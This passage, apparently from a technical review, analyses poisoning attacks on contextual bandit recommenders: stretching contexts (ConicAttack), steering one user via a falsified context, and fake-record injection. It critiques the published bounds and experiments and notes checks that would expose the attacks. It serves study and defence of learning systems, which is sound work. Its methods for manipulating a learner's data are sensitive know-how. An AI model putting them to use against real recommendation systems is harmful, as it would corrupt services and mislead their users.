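Factoring $\alpha^2$ out of the matrix gives the second form. Everything after $1/\alpha$ is the estimate LinUCB would have made from the true contexts with a smaller ridge constant, $\lambda/\alpha^2$. With a reasonable amount of data, the ridge constant has little effect, so the estimate is about $\theta_a/\alpha$.

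The uncertainty bonus shrinks too, because each stretched context adds $\alpha^2$ times as much to the design matrix as the true one would. The table shows both effects for one kind of visitor, whose context has length 1, with $\lambda=\beta_t=1$, $\alpha=4$ and a rival arm whose reward is always 0.9.

| Times LinUCB has chosen the rival | Estimate + bonus, true contexts | Score | Estimate + bonus, stretched contexts | Score |
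|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 + 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.21 + 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.82 + 0.30 | 1.12 | 0.22 + 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.89 + 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.22 + 0.02 | 0.25 |

The target's score stays above 0.5 here, so LinUCB chooses the rival only once. A larger $\beta_t$ would make it choose the rival more often.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Garcelon and colleagues' paper asked whether falsifying contexts differs from falsifying rewards. Both affect the regression in the same way. A decomposition in the appendix of Ding and colleagues' paper shows that moving a context by $c$ changes the estimate as if the new context were true and an attacker had added $-c^\top\theta$ to its reward. In the example, if the stretched context were true, its reward would average 3.6, but LinUCB receives 0.9, as if a reward attacker had subtracted 2.7. However, a false context arrives before LinUCB chooses, so it could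 also change the choice.

### Why the choice stays the same

ConicAttack avoids changing the choice because LinUCB's scores are proportional to the length of the context:

$$(\alpha x)^\top\hat\theta_a + \beta_a\|\alpha x\|_{V_a^{-1}} = \alpha\Big(x^\top\hat\theta_a + \beta_a\|x\|_{V_a^{-1}}\Big).$$

Every arm's score grows by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change and LinUCB still chooses the rival arm.

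The attacker wants LinUCB to choose the rival even after the context is stretched. If the stretched context made LinUCB switch to a target arm, LinUCB would record the target's true reward with a context that is too long, and the target's estimate would shrink too. Without such switches, the target's data stay clean, and all the data fit an attack-free problem in which the target arms have their true parameters, each rival has $\theta_a/\alpha$, and some contexts are long. In that problem, the best target is worth at least $\alpha\nu=2$ on a long context and a rival at most 1, so every choice of a rival adds at least 1 to the regret.

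The argument holds only when all arms share one context. The original LinUCB of Li and colleagues also allows each article to have its own feature vector, and then the attacker may not be able to scale every vector by the same factor. In the first worked example, the scores were 0.92 for politics, 1.00 for sport and 0.85 for the mixed article. If no vector may be longer than 1, an attacker who stretches every vector to that limit changes only the mixed one, because the politics and sport vectors already have length 1. The mixed vector grows by a factor of 1.41, which raises its score to 1.20, so LinUCB chooses the mixed article instead of sport.

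An attacker could instead stretch only the vector of the arm that LinUCB is about to choose. If that arm's score is positive, it still has the highest score after stretching, and the rest of the attack works when each arm has its own parameter vector. If all arms share one parameter vector, the ridge identity also fails, because the target's data fit $\theta^*$, the rivals' stretched data fit $\theta^*/\alpha$, and the regression fits a single vector to both.

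### One logarithm, two or three?

Proposition 2 of Garcelon and colleagues bounds how often LinUCB chooses arms outside the target set. It assumes that no true context is longer than $\nu L/2$, where $L$ is the longest context the learner expects. The attacker must know $\nu$, must be able to compute LinUCB's next choice, and must be able to attack in any round. Then with probability at least $1-K\delta$, the number of non-target rounds is at most

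$$32K^2\left(\frac{\lambda}{\alpha^2}+\sigma^2 d\,\log\frac{\lambda d+TL^2\alpha^2}{d\lambda\delta}\right)^3 .$$

The printed bound on the attack cost is $2/\nu$ times this. Both grow like $(\log T)^3$, although the abstract gives the cost as $O(\log T)$. At a million rounds, $\ln T$ is about 14 and its cube is about 2,600, which is more than $\sqrt T = 1{,}000$.

The proof supports neither rate. Write $N$ for the number of non-target rounds and $\ell$ for $\log(1+\alpha^2TL^2/(\lambda d))$. The last line of the proof is then

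$$N \le 4\sqrt{K N d\,\ell}\;\left(\frac{S\sqrt\lambda}{\alpha}+\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)+d\,\ell}\right).$$

It stops there, with $N$ on both sides. Dividing by $\sqrt N$ and squaring gives

$$N \le 16\,K d\,\ell\left(\frac{S\sqrt\lambda}{\alpha}+\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)+d\,\ell}\right)^2 ,$$

which grows like $Kd^2(\log T)^2$. (The term $S\sqrt\lambda/\alpha$ should be $S\sqrt\lambda$, since LinUCB doesn't adjust its radius for the stretching, but this doesn't affect the rate.) So the correct exponent is two, the same as for LinUCB under the noise rule and for the same reason. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, also have a squared logarithm in their regret bound for linear bandits with a fixed gap between the best arm and the rest, so a single logarithm would be a surprising result here.

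A bound with a cube is normally weaker than one with a square, but the printed bound isn't always weaker. With almost no noise, ten arms, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\alpha=4$, the printed bound is less than a thousandth of a round. LinUCB starts with every arm tied, so it can easily choose a rival in round one and exceed that bound.

When $L=1$, the extra factor of $2/\nu$ makes the cost bound looser than necessary. The limit on true contexts keeps $\alpha\|x\|$ at or below $L$, so each stretched round has a cost below $L$.

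### Does the attacker have to catch every round?

An attacker without white-box access could still compute LinUCB's next choice by running a copy of it, given the algorithm's settings and all the traffic from the first round. (Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, describe a black-box context attack that learns a model of the victim from its observed choices.)

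The requirement to attack in any round is probably stricter than necessary. Suppose a fraction $p$ of an arm's data for one kind of visitor come from stretched contexts. If we ignore the ridge constant, least squares gives the arm's true worth multiplied by

$$\frac{1-p+\alpha p}{1-p+\alpha^2 p} .$$

Long contexts carry more weight in this average, 16 times as much when $\alpha=4$. The estimate for the rival worth 0.9 therefore falls below 0.5 once more than one in twelve of the rival's records is false. An attacker who misses some rounds or starts late may still succeed. After LinUCB has chosen the rival in 110,000 unattacked rounds, a little over 10,000 rounds with stretched contexts would bring the rival's estimate below the target's. This calculation leaves out the bonuses and covers only one kind of visitor, and the published proof doesn't extend to attackers who miss rounds or start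 late.

### Contexts that are too long

The length condition in Proposition 2 is demanding. With $\nu=0.5$, every true context must be at most a quarter of the maximum length $L$ that the learner allows for. If the target is an article with a 2% click-through rate, the fraction is one hundredth. The target's parameter vector must also have length at least $2/L$, because a context of length at most $\nu L/2$ has to produce a reward of $\nu$. Ding and colleagues, like many others, limit both contexts and parameter vectors to length 1, and no problem satisfies the condition under those limits.

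When the condition fails, some stretched contexts are longer than $L$. A site can reject those automatically. Garcelon and colleagues add that such an attack might work only because it breaks an assumption LinUCB relies on. They therefore clip the factor, using

$$\alpha(x)=\min\{2/\nu,\;L/\|x\|_2\} .$$

With clipping, a visitor's context that already has length $L$ can't be stretched at all. Contexts are also stretched by different factors for different visitors, so the ridge identity no longer applies, and Garcelon and colleagues have no bound for the clipped attack. They say that clipping doesn't benefit the attacker.

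One of the NeurIPS reviewers found the step poorly motivated for another reason, which is that the attacked contexts differ in length from the honest ones even when the length condition holds. With $\nu=0.5$ they can be up to four times as long as any honest context, so a site that knows what its contexts usually look like could notice them, although all of them are within the limit. On a site like Yahoo's, where one feature is always 1, the change would be hard to miss because that feature would become 4. If a site rescales every context to the same length before passing it to LinUCB, the attack has no effect.

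The paper's appendix describes an attack on a version of LinUCB that updates from batches of stored records and doesn't check context lengths. The attacker rewrites some records in one batch, giving each rival arm a reward of zero on a few extremely long contexts. With high probability, LinUCB then chooses the target arm in every later round. For ten arms, 30 features, a million rounds, $L=1$ and $\nu=0.5$, the formula gives 270 false records, each with a context longer than 12,000. The total size of the changes grows only like $\sqrt T$, but here it is about 3.3 million, and a simple check on context length would catch the attack.

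### What happened in the experiments

Garcelon and colleagues tested the clipped attack on the same three data sets as their reward attacks. They picked 30% of the arms at random as targets, which came to three arms in the synthetic problem, 12 jokes and more than 1,100 films. They gave the attacker the exact value of $\nu$. The table shows how often each learner chose a target arm, averaged over 20 runs of a million rounds each.

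| Learner | Synthetic: no attack → attack | Jester: no attack → attack | MovieLens: no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.91% → 98.55% | 26.59% → 98.36% | 31.13% → 99.61% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 25.7% → 89.71% | 25.85% → 99.85% | 31.78% → 99.92% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.2% → 30.93% | 26.10% → 97.26% | 33.24% → 98.82% |

The true contexts did not satisfy the length condition, so the theorem does not cover LinUCB's results, but they are not too surprising. For a given visitor, the attacker only needs a factor somewhat larger than the ratio of the rival's worth to the best target's. If those are 0.9 and 0.8, any factor above 1.125 is enough. The attacker needs $2/\nu$ only when it knows nothing except $\nu$ and has to allow for the worst case. With a thousand films to choose from, the best target is probably a close second for most visitors, so a small factor would be enough.

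That also makes this an easy version of the task. Garcelon and colleagues tried larger target sets, with 60% and 90% of the arms, but they did not report results for ConicAttack with a single target arm, the setting they used for their reward attacks. An advertiser with one product to sell therefore can't use this table to estimate its chances of success.

### Learners that choose at random

The proof doesn't cover Thompson sampling or epsilon-greedy, but the rescaling step would still work. Once Thompson sampling has drawn its parameter vectors, multiplying the context by $\alpha$ multiplies every predicted reward by $\alpha$, so the algorithm chooses the same arm. But the attacker has to act without seeing the draw, so it makes two kinds of mistakes.

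If the attacker expects a target arm but the learner draws a rival, the rival's record is not stretched. This does little harm to the attack because, by the formula above, stretched records outweigh unstretched ones. The attack suffers much more when the attacker expects a rival but the learner draws a target, because the target's record is then stretched. In the running example, a target worth 0.5 looks no better than the rival's 0.225 once about 15% of the target's records are stretched.

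Garcelon and colleagues suspect that this second mistake is why the share for Thompson sampling rose only from 27.2% to 30.93% on the synthetic data. The idea is plausible, and the damage could compound. As the target's estimate falls, the learner chooses rivals more often, so the attacker stretches more contexts and a growing proportion of the target's records is false. If the attacker ended up stretching every context, all the arms' estimates would shrink together and their original ranking would return, which would fit a share so close to the unattacked one.

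This explanation is still a conjecture. Counting how often the learner chose a target on a stretched context would have tested it directly, but the paper reports no such count. The explanation also doesn't account for why the attack succeeded almost completely against Thompson sampling on Jester and MovieLens, where the draws are just as hidden from the attacker. And all 20 synthetic runs used the same randomly generated problem, so the result may be specific to that problem.

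Epsilon-greedy fits the explanation better. Its random choices become rarer over time, so an attacker who can read its estimates can predict nearly all its later choices. In most rounds, epsilon-greedy is as predictable as LinUCB, although Garcelon and colleagues call its vulnerability surprising because their theory doesn't cover it.

On the synthetic data, the attack on Thompson sampling failed by both of the usual standards, because the target share stayed low and the attack cost grew linearly. But the learner's regret still grew linearly, so the attack did lasting damage. Random choice also offers little protection against false rewards, as the results for the noise rule showed. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports more generally that random exploration may help in some settings, but that even a small amount of reward corruption causes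 Thompson sampling significant regret.

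## Which users can be steered by changing only their own context?

ConicAttack needs access to every visitor's context. Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls only one user's context, for example through malware that edits the browsing history a site receives. On each of this user's visits, the attacker looks for the smallest change to her context that makes LinUCB choose a target arm immediately. As before, each arm has its own parameter vector, the user responds according to her true context, and the attacker can read LinUCB's estimates.

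Write $x_u$ for the user's true context, $y$ for the change and $A^\dagger$ for the set of target arms. The attacker solves

$$\min_y \|y\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{a\notin A^\dagger}\,\max_{\theta\in\mathcal C_{t,a}}(x_u+y)^\top\theta+\xi \;\le\; \max_{a\in A^\dagger}\,\max_{\theta\in\mathcal C_{t,a}}(x_u+y)^\top\theta .$$

Each inner maximum is an arm's LinUCB score, which is its estimated reward plus its exploration bonus. The attacker chooses $\xi>0$, the minimum margin by which the best target arm's score must exceed every non-target arm's score.

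This problem isn't convex, because the right side of the constraint is a maximum. Suppose there is a single feature, the rival's parameter is known to be 0, and the target's parameter could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. LinUCB then gives the target a score of $0.5|x|$. With $\xi=0.1$, the contexts −0.2 and 0.2 both satisfy the constraint, but their midpoint 0 doesn't. A solver that improves its answer in small steps can therefore get stuck on the wrong side of 0.

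### When does a suitable context exist?

Garcelon and colleagues prove that the problem has a solution exactly when some point of a target arm's confidence set lies outside the convex hull of all the non-target arms' confidence sets.

Call that hull $H$, and suppose a target's confidence set contains a point $\theta$ outside it. Since $H$ is convex, closed and bounded, a hyperplane separates it from $\theta$. In other words, there are a vector $v$ and numbers $c_1<c_2$ with

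$$h^\top v\le c_1 \;\text{ for every } h\in H, \qquad \theta^\top v\ge c_2 .$$

If the attacker shows LinUCB the context $v$, no rival scores above $c_1$ and a target scores at least $c_2$. Multiplying $v$ by $\xi/(c_2-c_1)$ makes the target's lead at least $\xi$, so the attacker can set $y = \frac{\xi}{c_2-c_1}v - x_u$.

Now suppose every point of the targets' confidence sets lies inside $H$. Any such point is a weighted average $\theta=\sum_i w_i h_i$ of points from the rivals' sets. For every context $x$,

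$$x^\top\theta=\sum_i w_i\,x^\top h_i\le\max_i x^\top h_i ,$$

so some rival scores at least as high as the best target. LinUCB could then choose a target only by breaking a tie in its favour.

A small example shows the geometry once LinUCB has so much data that each confidence set is practically a point. Let the rivals' parameter vectors be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the target's $(0.4,0.4)$. The rivals' hull is the line segment between them, and the target lies just below it. The context $(-1,-1)$ gives each rival a predicted reward of −1 and the target −0.8, so LinUCB chooses the target. If we add a rival at $(0,0)$, the hull becomes a triangle that contains the target:

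$$(0.4,0.4)=0.4\,(1,0)+0.4\,(0,1)+0.2\,(0,0).$$

No context works any more. At $(-1,-1)$, for instance, the new rival's predicted reward is 0.

The condition does not depend on $x_u$, so in any given round, an attacker who can submit any vector can steer either every user to the target or none of them. The attacker can pick a separate false context for each user, so the theorem suggests that steering several users at once is less of a problem than a NeurIPS reviewer of Garcelon and colleagues' paper suspected. Users can still interfere with one another later, through the false records their visits leave.

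### How far must the context move?

The size of the change needed depends on the user's true context. The table gives the distance from that context to the nearest one that makes the target best, when the two rivals are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and $\xi$ is negligible.

| User's true context | Target at $(0.7,0.7)$ | Target at $(0.4,0.4)$ | Target at $(0.4,0.4)$, extra rival at $(0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
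| $(1,0)$ | 0.39 | 1.00 | impossible |
| $(1,0.3)$ | 0.12 | 1.04 | impossible |
| $(0.7,0.7)$ | 0 | 0.99 | impossible |

Each distance in the middle column is the length of the user's context. The target at $(0.4,0.4)$ wins only when both features are negative, so the smallest successful attack moves both features to just below zero.

As with ConicAttack, rescaling a context doesn't change LinUCB's choice, so if any context makes the target best, a tiny version of it does too. If an attack is possible and $\xi$ is small, it therefore never has to move the context by much more than the original context's length.

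### Contexts that a site would accept

The theorem allows any vector as a context, including ones no real user could have. If features can't be negative, as with counts and percentages, the context $(-1,-1)$ is impossible. The target at $(0.4,0.4)$ is then safe even without the third rival, because the average of the other two is $(0.5,0.5)$, which is higher in both coordinates. More generally, with non-negative features, the attack fails if an average of the rivals is at least as high as the target in every coordinate.

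Limiting only the length of the context vector protects less well, because the attacker can shorten a false context until it passes the check. The target arm's lead shrinks in proportion, however.

A constant feature removes this freedom if the site checks that it equals 1. Suppose a rival is worth 0.5 to everyone and the target is worth $0.1+0.2z$ to a user with feature $z$. The rival's parameter vector is $(0,0.5)$ and the target's is $(0.2,0.1)$, so the target is outside the rival's one-point hull and the theorem allows an attack. But the attack needs $z>2$, so no acceptable context works if $z$ is a proportion between 0 and 1. If the site doesn't check the constant, the attacker can submit $(0.3,0.1)$, for which the target scores 0.07 and the rival 0.05.

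### Hulls of parameters and hulls of arm features

Whether a reward attacker can promote an arm also depends on a convex hull when all arms share one parameter vector. The geometry is the same because the predicted reward is an inner product in both cases, but the attacks differ in which of the two vectors the attacker controls.

| | Reward attack, shared parameters | Context attack, separate parameters |
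|---|---|---|
| Points that form the hull | the arms' feature vectors | the arms' parameter vectors, or LinUCB's confidence sets for them |
| What the attacker chooses | a false parameter vector | a false context |
| Restriction on that choice | the target's own reward must stay the same | none in the theorem |
| How long the effect lasts | the rest of the run | one visit |

The restriction can reverse the answer. Take $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the target $(0.4,0.4)$ again, now as feature vectors, with the true parameter vector $(0.5,0.5)$. The rivals' average is 1.25 times the target, so Wang and colleagues' attackability index is $0.4\times(1-1.25)=-0.1$, and no reward attack of sublinear cost can promote the target. A false parameter vector along $(-1,-1)$ would make the target look best, but only by changing the target's own reward, which has a linear cost. A context attacker doesn't have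 this problem. When the target is inside the rivals' hull, as it is after adding $(0,0)$, neither attack works.

A reward attacker who wants to steer only one user faces a different obstacle. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who rewrites the rewards in a site's log before the learner updates, so that one chosen user sees one chosen article. The attack fails only if, for some rival article, neither the target article's past data nor the rival's contain any information about this user's context, and the rival's bonus is too large for the target to have the required lead. Otherwise the attacker can move the estimates as far as necessary. Whether the attack is feasible depends on the user and the log, not on the arms' positions relative to one another.

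How often the hull prevents an attack depends on the number of features. Language models choose words in the same way, by scoring each word's vector against a vector for the preceding text, and *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves that a word whose vector is inside the hull of the others can never rank first. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 language and translation models for words or word fragments that could never rank first. They found some in only 13 models, although a typical translation model has a vocabulary of about 30,000 and only about 1,000 dimensions. Contextual bandits often use far fewer features, so this result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that learned vectors with many dimensions are seldom inside the hull.

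### Why the answer changes over time

Before LinUCB has any data, its confidence sets are all identical. The targets' sets therefore lie inside the convex hull of the rivals' sets, and the attacker can't find a context that gives a target a higher upper confidence bound than every rival. As LinUCB tries the rivals, their sets shrink, and the set of a rarely tried target starts to extend outside that hull.

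This can make an attack possible on a target whose true parameter vector is inside the hull. In the triangle example, $(0.4,0.4)$ is 0.14 away from the nearest edge. Suppose LinUCB has precise estimates of the rivals' parameters and has tried the target $n$ times in each of the two feature directions, with contexts of length 1 and $\lambda=\beta_t=1$. The target's confidence set is then a circle of radius $1/\sqrt{1+n}$. If the estimate of the target is accurate, the circle extends outside the triangle as long as $n<49$. Every successful attack adds data on the target, so repeated attacks gradually remove this opportunity.

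Garcelon and colleagues show that if an arm is the best choice for some honest visitors, the feasibility condition holds in all but about $\sqrt T$ rounds when nobody attacks. Whenever the condition fails, LinUCB can't choose that arm for anyone, so it loses reward if one of those visitors arrives. The constant factor can be large. If the arm is best for 5% of visits, by at least 0.1, and the regret over a million rounds is 2,000, the upper bound on the number of rounds in which the condition fails is $2{,}000/(0.05\times0.1)=400{,}000$.

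This guarantee disappears once the attack begins, because LinUCB stores the user's true response with the false context. The theorem itself still applies, since it uses whatever confidence sets LinUCB currently has, but the sets may no longer contain the true parameters. The false records can hurt or help the attacker:

- With the target at $(0.7,0.7)$, the cheapest disguise for a user at $(1,0)$ is about $(0.84,0.36)$. LinUCB expects a reward of 0.84 from the target there but receives only 0.7 on average. The target's estimate falls, and the attacker soon needs a larger change.
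- With the target at $(0.4,0.4)$ and the disguise $(-1,-1)$, LinUCB expects −0.8 and receives 0.4. The target now looks better for that disguise, so the next attack is easier.

In the second case, enough false records could move the estimate to a point like $(-0.2,-0.2)$, which is outside even the triangle. An attacker who starts while the target's confidence set is still wide might therefore keep the attack possible after honest data would have ended it. The same records would also make the target look worse for honest users with positive features.

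### Versions that are easier to solve

Garcelon and colleagues propose a convex version of the problem for one target arm at a time. It ignores the target's bonus and requires the plain estimate to beat every rival's full score. With $x=x_u+y$, the constraint is

$$x^\top\hat\theta_a+\beta_a\|x\|_{V_a^{-1}}+\xi\;\le\;x^\top\hat\theta_\dagger\quad\text{for every rival } a .$$

This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves reliably. If there are several targets, the attacker solves it once for each and uses the solution that changes the context least.

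This makes the constraint stricter, although the paper calls it a relaxation. Any solution also works against the real LinUCB, but the stricter constraint excludes some attacks that would work. A solution exists only if the target's estimate, the center of its confidence set, is outside the rivals' hull. The attacker could recover the excluded attacks by replacing $\hat\theta_\dagger$ with other points of the target's confidence set and solving the convex problem for each. If the full problem has a solution, at least one of those points works.

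Against linear Thompson sampling, the attacker can only aim for a high probability of success, at least $1-\delta$. For a given context, the difference between the target's drawn reward and a rival's is normally distributed. The attacker limits each rival's chance of winning to $\delta$ divided by the number of rivals, so that all their chances together are at most $\delta$. This gives

$$x^\top(\hat\theta_\dagger-\hat\theta_a)-\xi\;\ge\;\upsilon\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\delta}{K-|A^\dagger|}\right)\|x\|_{V_a^{-1}+V_\dagger^{-1}} ,$$

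where $\upsilon$ sets how widely the learner's draws spread and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This is again a second-order cone program. For $\delta=5\%$, the target must lead by about 2.5 standard deviations against nine rivals and 4.2 against 3,793. Uncertainty about the target makes this attack harder, because it widens the spread that the lead has to overcome. In the full attack on LinUCB, the same uncertainty raises the target's score.

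Epsilon-greedy has no exploration bonus, so its constraints are linear. The attacker only needs the target arm's estimate to lie outside the convex hull of the other arms' estimates.

### What happened in the experiments

Garcelon and colleagues ran each attack 40 times, for a million rounds each time. They picked the infected user at random from 100 equally likely contexts and targeted the arm with the lowest expected reward for that user. The table shows how often the attack got the target arm chosen for that user, and the share of arms whose parameter vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others.

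| | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no attack | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.39% |
| LinUCB, relaxed attack | 13.76% | 97.81% | 4.09% |
| LinUCB, full attack | 88.30% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| Epsilon-greedy, no attack | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Epsilon-greedy, full attack | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| Thompson sampling, no attack | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Thompson sampling, relaxed attack | 18.21% | 80.48% | 5.56% |
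| Arms inside the hull | 20% | 5% | 8% |

They suggest that the attacks suit Jester because its vectors are well separated from the hull. But the shares in the last row don't explain the results well. MovieLens has a smaller share of arms inside the hull than the synthetic data, yet the relaxed attacks did worse on MovieLens.

The way they chose the targets also makes the share largely irrelevant. If an arm is the worst for context $x_u$, it is the best for $-x_u$, so its true parameter vector can't be inside the hull of the others. Every target in these experiments was therefore one that an attacker could promote, at least once LinUCB knew the parameters well. The results for epsilon-greedy fit this, because that attack depends only on the estimates and almost never failed, even on the synthetic data. (Liu and Lai (2021), in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*,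 assume the opposite about their target. Their attacker secretly swaps the chosen arm for another one, which can't make a rival look worse than the worst arm, so they assume that the target is never the worst.)

The figure of 20% is doubtful because the synthetic problems have more features than arms. Grivas and colleagues point out that every ranking is possible when the number of dimensions is at least the number of options minus one, so none of ten random vectors in 30 dimensions should be inside the convex hull of the rest. The figure may come from problems with other dimensions, or it may measure something else, such as the hull of the confidence sets.

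The rivals' bonuses are a likelier reason for the failures of the relaxed attack. LinUCB tries an arm until its score no longer stands out, so for a user it has served honestly for a long time, the arms' scores end up roughly level. Suppose three arms are worth 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 to such a user, the last is the target, and all three scores are near 0.9. Flipping the sign of the context flips the estimates but leaves the bonuses unchanged:

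| Arm | Estimate for $x_u$ | Bonus | Estimate for $-x_u$ | Score for $-x_u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Other rival | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Target | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The full attack succeeds with this context because the target has the highest score. The relaxed attack scores the target at −0.2 and rejects the context, since the other rival scores 0.1. This is only one context, and the calculation assumes honest visits before the attack, but it shows that the relaxed attack can reject a context that works. LinUCB has only about 260 rounds per film on average on MovieLens, compared with 25,000 per joke on Jester, so many rivals on MovieLens keep large bonuses.

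The bonuses explain the synthetic result less well, because ten arms share a million rounds there. The full attack's 88.30% is also unexplained. Garcelon and colleagues solved the non-convex problem with a general-purpose local solver, which can miss a solution that exists, and they don't report how many failures were cases with no solution.

For Thompson sampling, the attacker aimed for a 95% chance of success whenever the convex problem had a solution. The 18.21% success rate on the synthetic data therefore means that a solution existed for at most about 19% of the infected user's visits. On MovieLens, the upper bound is about 6%.

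### Why the total cost grows linearly

The earlier attacks come to need little intervention because LinUCB learns to choose the target arm on its own. Here, LinUCB never receives the infected user's true context while the attack runs, and the other users keep supplying unaltered data. If the attacker stops, LinUCB will probably choose another arm on the infected user's next visit, so the attacker has to change her context at every visit.

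As long as the estimates stay near the truth, each change must be at least a fixed size. With 100 equally likely contexts, the infected user accounts for about 10,000 of a million rounds. If each visit requires a change of 0.39, as for the user at $(1,0)$ with the target at $(0.7,0.7)$, the total change is 3,900, and it doubles when the number of rounds doubles. Garcelon and colleagues found that the total change grew linearly with the number of rounds on all three data sets. The full attack on LinUCB required less total change than the relaxed one, and the attack on Thompson sampling required the most because it needs a large lead to succeed with 95% probability.

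This attack falls short of the usual standard because its total change grows linearly over time and it steers only one user. But an attacker interested in that user may care more about the size of each change than about the total. An attacker with a fixed budget can also leave some visits unchanged. The black-box attack in *Learning to Attack* (2026), for example, makes a limited number of changes and chooses the rounds in which to make them.

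## How realistic is the access these attacks assume?

Most of the attacks so far assume the attacker can alter any visitor's context or click report, which few outsiders can do. An outsider is more likely to control one visitor's device, a set of fake accounts, or the description of a product the site might recommend.

| Position | What the attacker can change | Attack it permits | Assumption that fails |
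|---|---|---|---|
| Between all visitors and the site | every context and reward | the noise rule, and ConicAttack if the attacker can predict LinUCB's choices | that an outsider could get there |
| On one visitor's device | her context and her clicks | the one-user context attack | that the attacker can read LinUCB's estimates |
| Behind many fake accounts | nothing genuine, but the attacker can add records | fake-data injection against learners without contexts | that the attacker can alter genuine feedback |
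| Owner of one product | the features of one arm | misreporting, if each arm has its own features | that the attacker can alter rewards or other arms |

### Access to all traffic, or to one device

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that nobody can keep overwriting the ratings that thousands of real customers submit. That is true of an outsider, but an employee, a supplier of tracking software or an intruder may not need to control all the traffic. The noise rule requires only access to the system that records clicks, while ConicAttack requires access to the system that assembles each visitor's features before LinUCB chooses an arm.

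Malware on one visitor's computer gives the attacker her context, but LinUCB's estimates also depend on data from everyone else's visits, which her computer never receives. The attacker doesn't set her feature vector directly and, on a site like Yahoo's, would have to find a browsing history that produces the required features. Falsifying her clicks has little effect on other visitors' recommendations. If she accounts for 1% of visits, recording all of them as non-clicks lowers a rival arm's average reward from 0.9 to 0.891.

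### Poisoning contexts without reading the learner's estimates

Telikani and Gandomi designed their attack, AdvBandit, for an attacker who can't read the learner's estimates and sees no rewards. The attacker still sits between the environment and the learner, sees every true context and every choice, and can change the features of every arm. The attack has four components:

1. A neural network learns to predict the victim's choices from the contexts. It estimates a reward and an uncertainty for each arm and adds them, as a UCB learner would. This network is the attacker's surrogate for the victim. The attacker retrains it every 100 rounds on the latest 400, because the victim keeps learning.
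2. A selection rule decides whether to attack the current round. It considers the chance of success, the reward the victim would lose and how suspicious the context already looks, and it passes over rounds that score badly on any of these.
3. A second bandit algorithm, run by the attacker, sets three weights: how much to favour success, how much to keep the features looking normal, and how much to avoid sudden changes between one attack and the next.
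4. Gradient descent on the surrogate finds the false features, moving each feature by at most 0.3.

The target is whichever arm the surrogate rates lowest in that round, so it changes from round to round, whereas an advertiser would want the same arm every time.

Telikani and Gandomi ran the attack on five contextual bandits, four of which use neural networks to predict rewards. They ran it for 5,000 rounds and allowed it to interfere in at most 200 of them. The data were restaurant ratings from Yelp, film ratings from MovieLens, and Disin, a collection of real and fake news articles. In each round the learner had ten options, only one of which gave a reward. Unusually for a recommender, that option was a badly rated restaurant or film, or the fake article.

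The paper claims 2.8 times as much victim regret as other attacks cause, not 2.8 times the regret of an unattacked learner. Its numbers also conflict. For one neural victim on Yelp, with the same budget, three tables give the regret as 673, 573 and 393. The advantage over the best rival attack is 1.3 to 1.9 times across budgets in the table with 393, but about 3 times in another table.

If the reported regret of 673 is right, the attack did lasting damage. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so 200 attacked rounds can account for at most 200 of that regret. Ordinary learning mistakes probably don't explain the rest, because total regret was only 134 when the features were changed at random.

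The paper's theorem on victim regret adds little support. It relies on a lemma under which an attack succeeds whenever the target arm is sufficiently worse than the best arm, after allowing for the size of the attacker's change. If the attacker changes nothing, the lemma implies that the learner chooses an arm because it is clearly worse, which can't be right.

Telikani and Gandomi attacked one linear victim, which they describe as linear UCB with a robust update rule, citing the robust learner of Ding and colleagues. They report a success rate against it of 58.2% in the main text but 41% in the appendix. Another victim, NeuralLinUCB, runs a linear bandit on features learned by a neural network, and the attack succeeded against it 76.6% of the time on Yelp. They did not test the attack on plain LinUCB.

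An attacker with the same access could build a more exact surrogate for LinUCB. An attacker who knows the algorithm's settings can compute its uncertainty bonuses exactly, because they don't depend on rewards, and can then use its choices to learn about its estimates. But in the separate-parameter model, the choices reveal only differences between arms' estimates, because adding the same vector to every estimate changes no choice. These differences are enough to steer a single visit, but they don't provide the lower bound on the target's worth that ConicAttack needs.

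### Fake accounts and fake clicks

In Zeng and colleagues' model, the attacker adds fake records but leaves genuine feedback unchanged. Each fake record names an arm and gives it a reward within the normal range, such as a one-star review, and the learner treats the record as genuine. To succeed, the attack must meet the usual standard on the genuine rounds while keeping both the number of fake records and their total distance from the arms' true averages sublinear.

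Their first attack is on context-free UCB. The attacker picks a number $\delta_0$ and waits until UCB has tried a rival $N=\ln T/\delta_0^2$ times. The attacker then adds records with the lowest possible reward until the rival's average falls to a benchmark. This benchmark lies below a cautious estimate of the target's average by a margin of $3\sigma\delta_0$. As in the attack of Jun and colleagues, UCB returns to the rival only when its bonus exceeds the margin, and

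$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}} \le 3\sigma\delta_0 \quad\text{as long as}\quad t\le e^{N\delta_0^2}=T .$$

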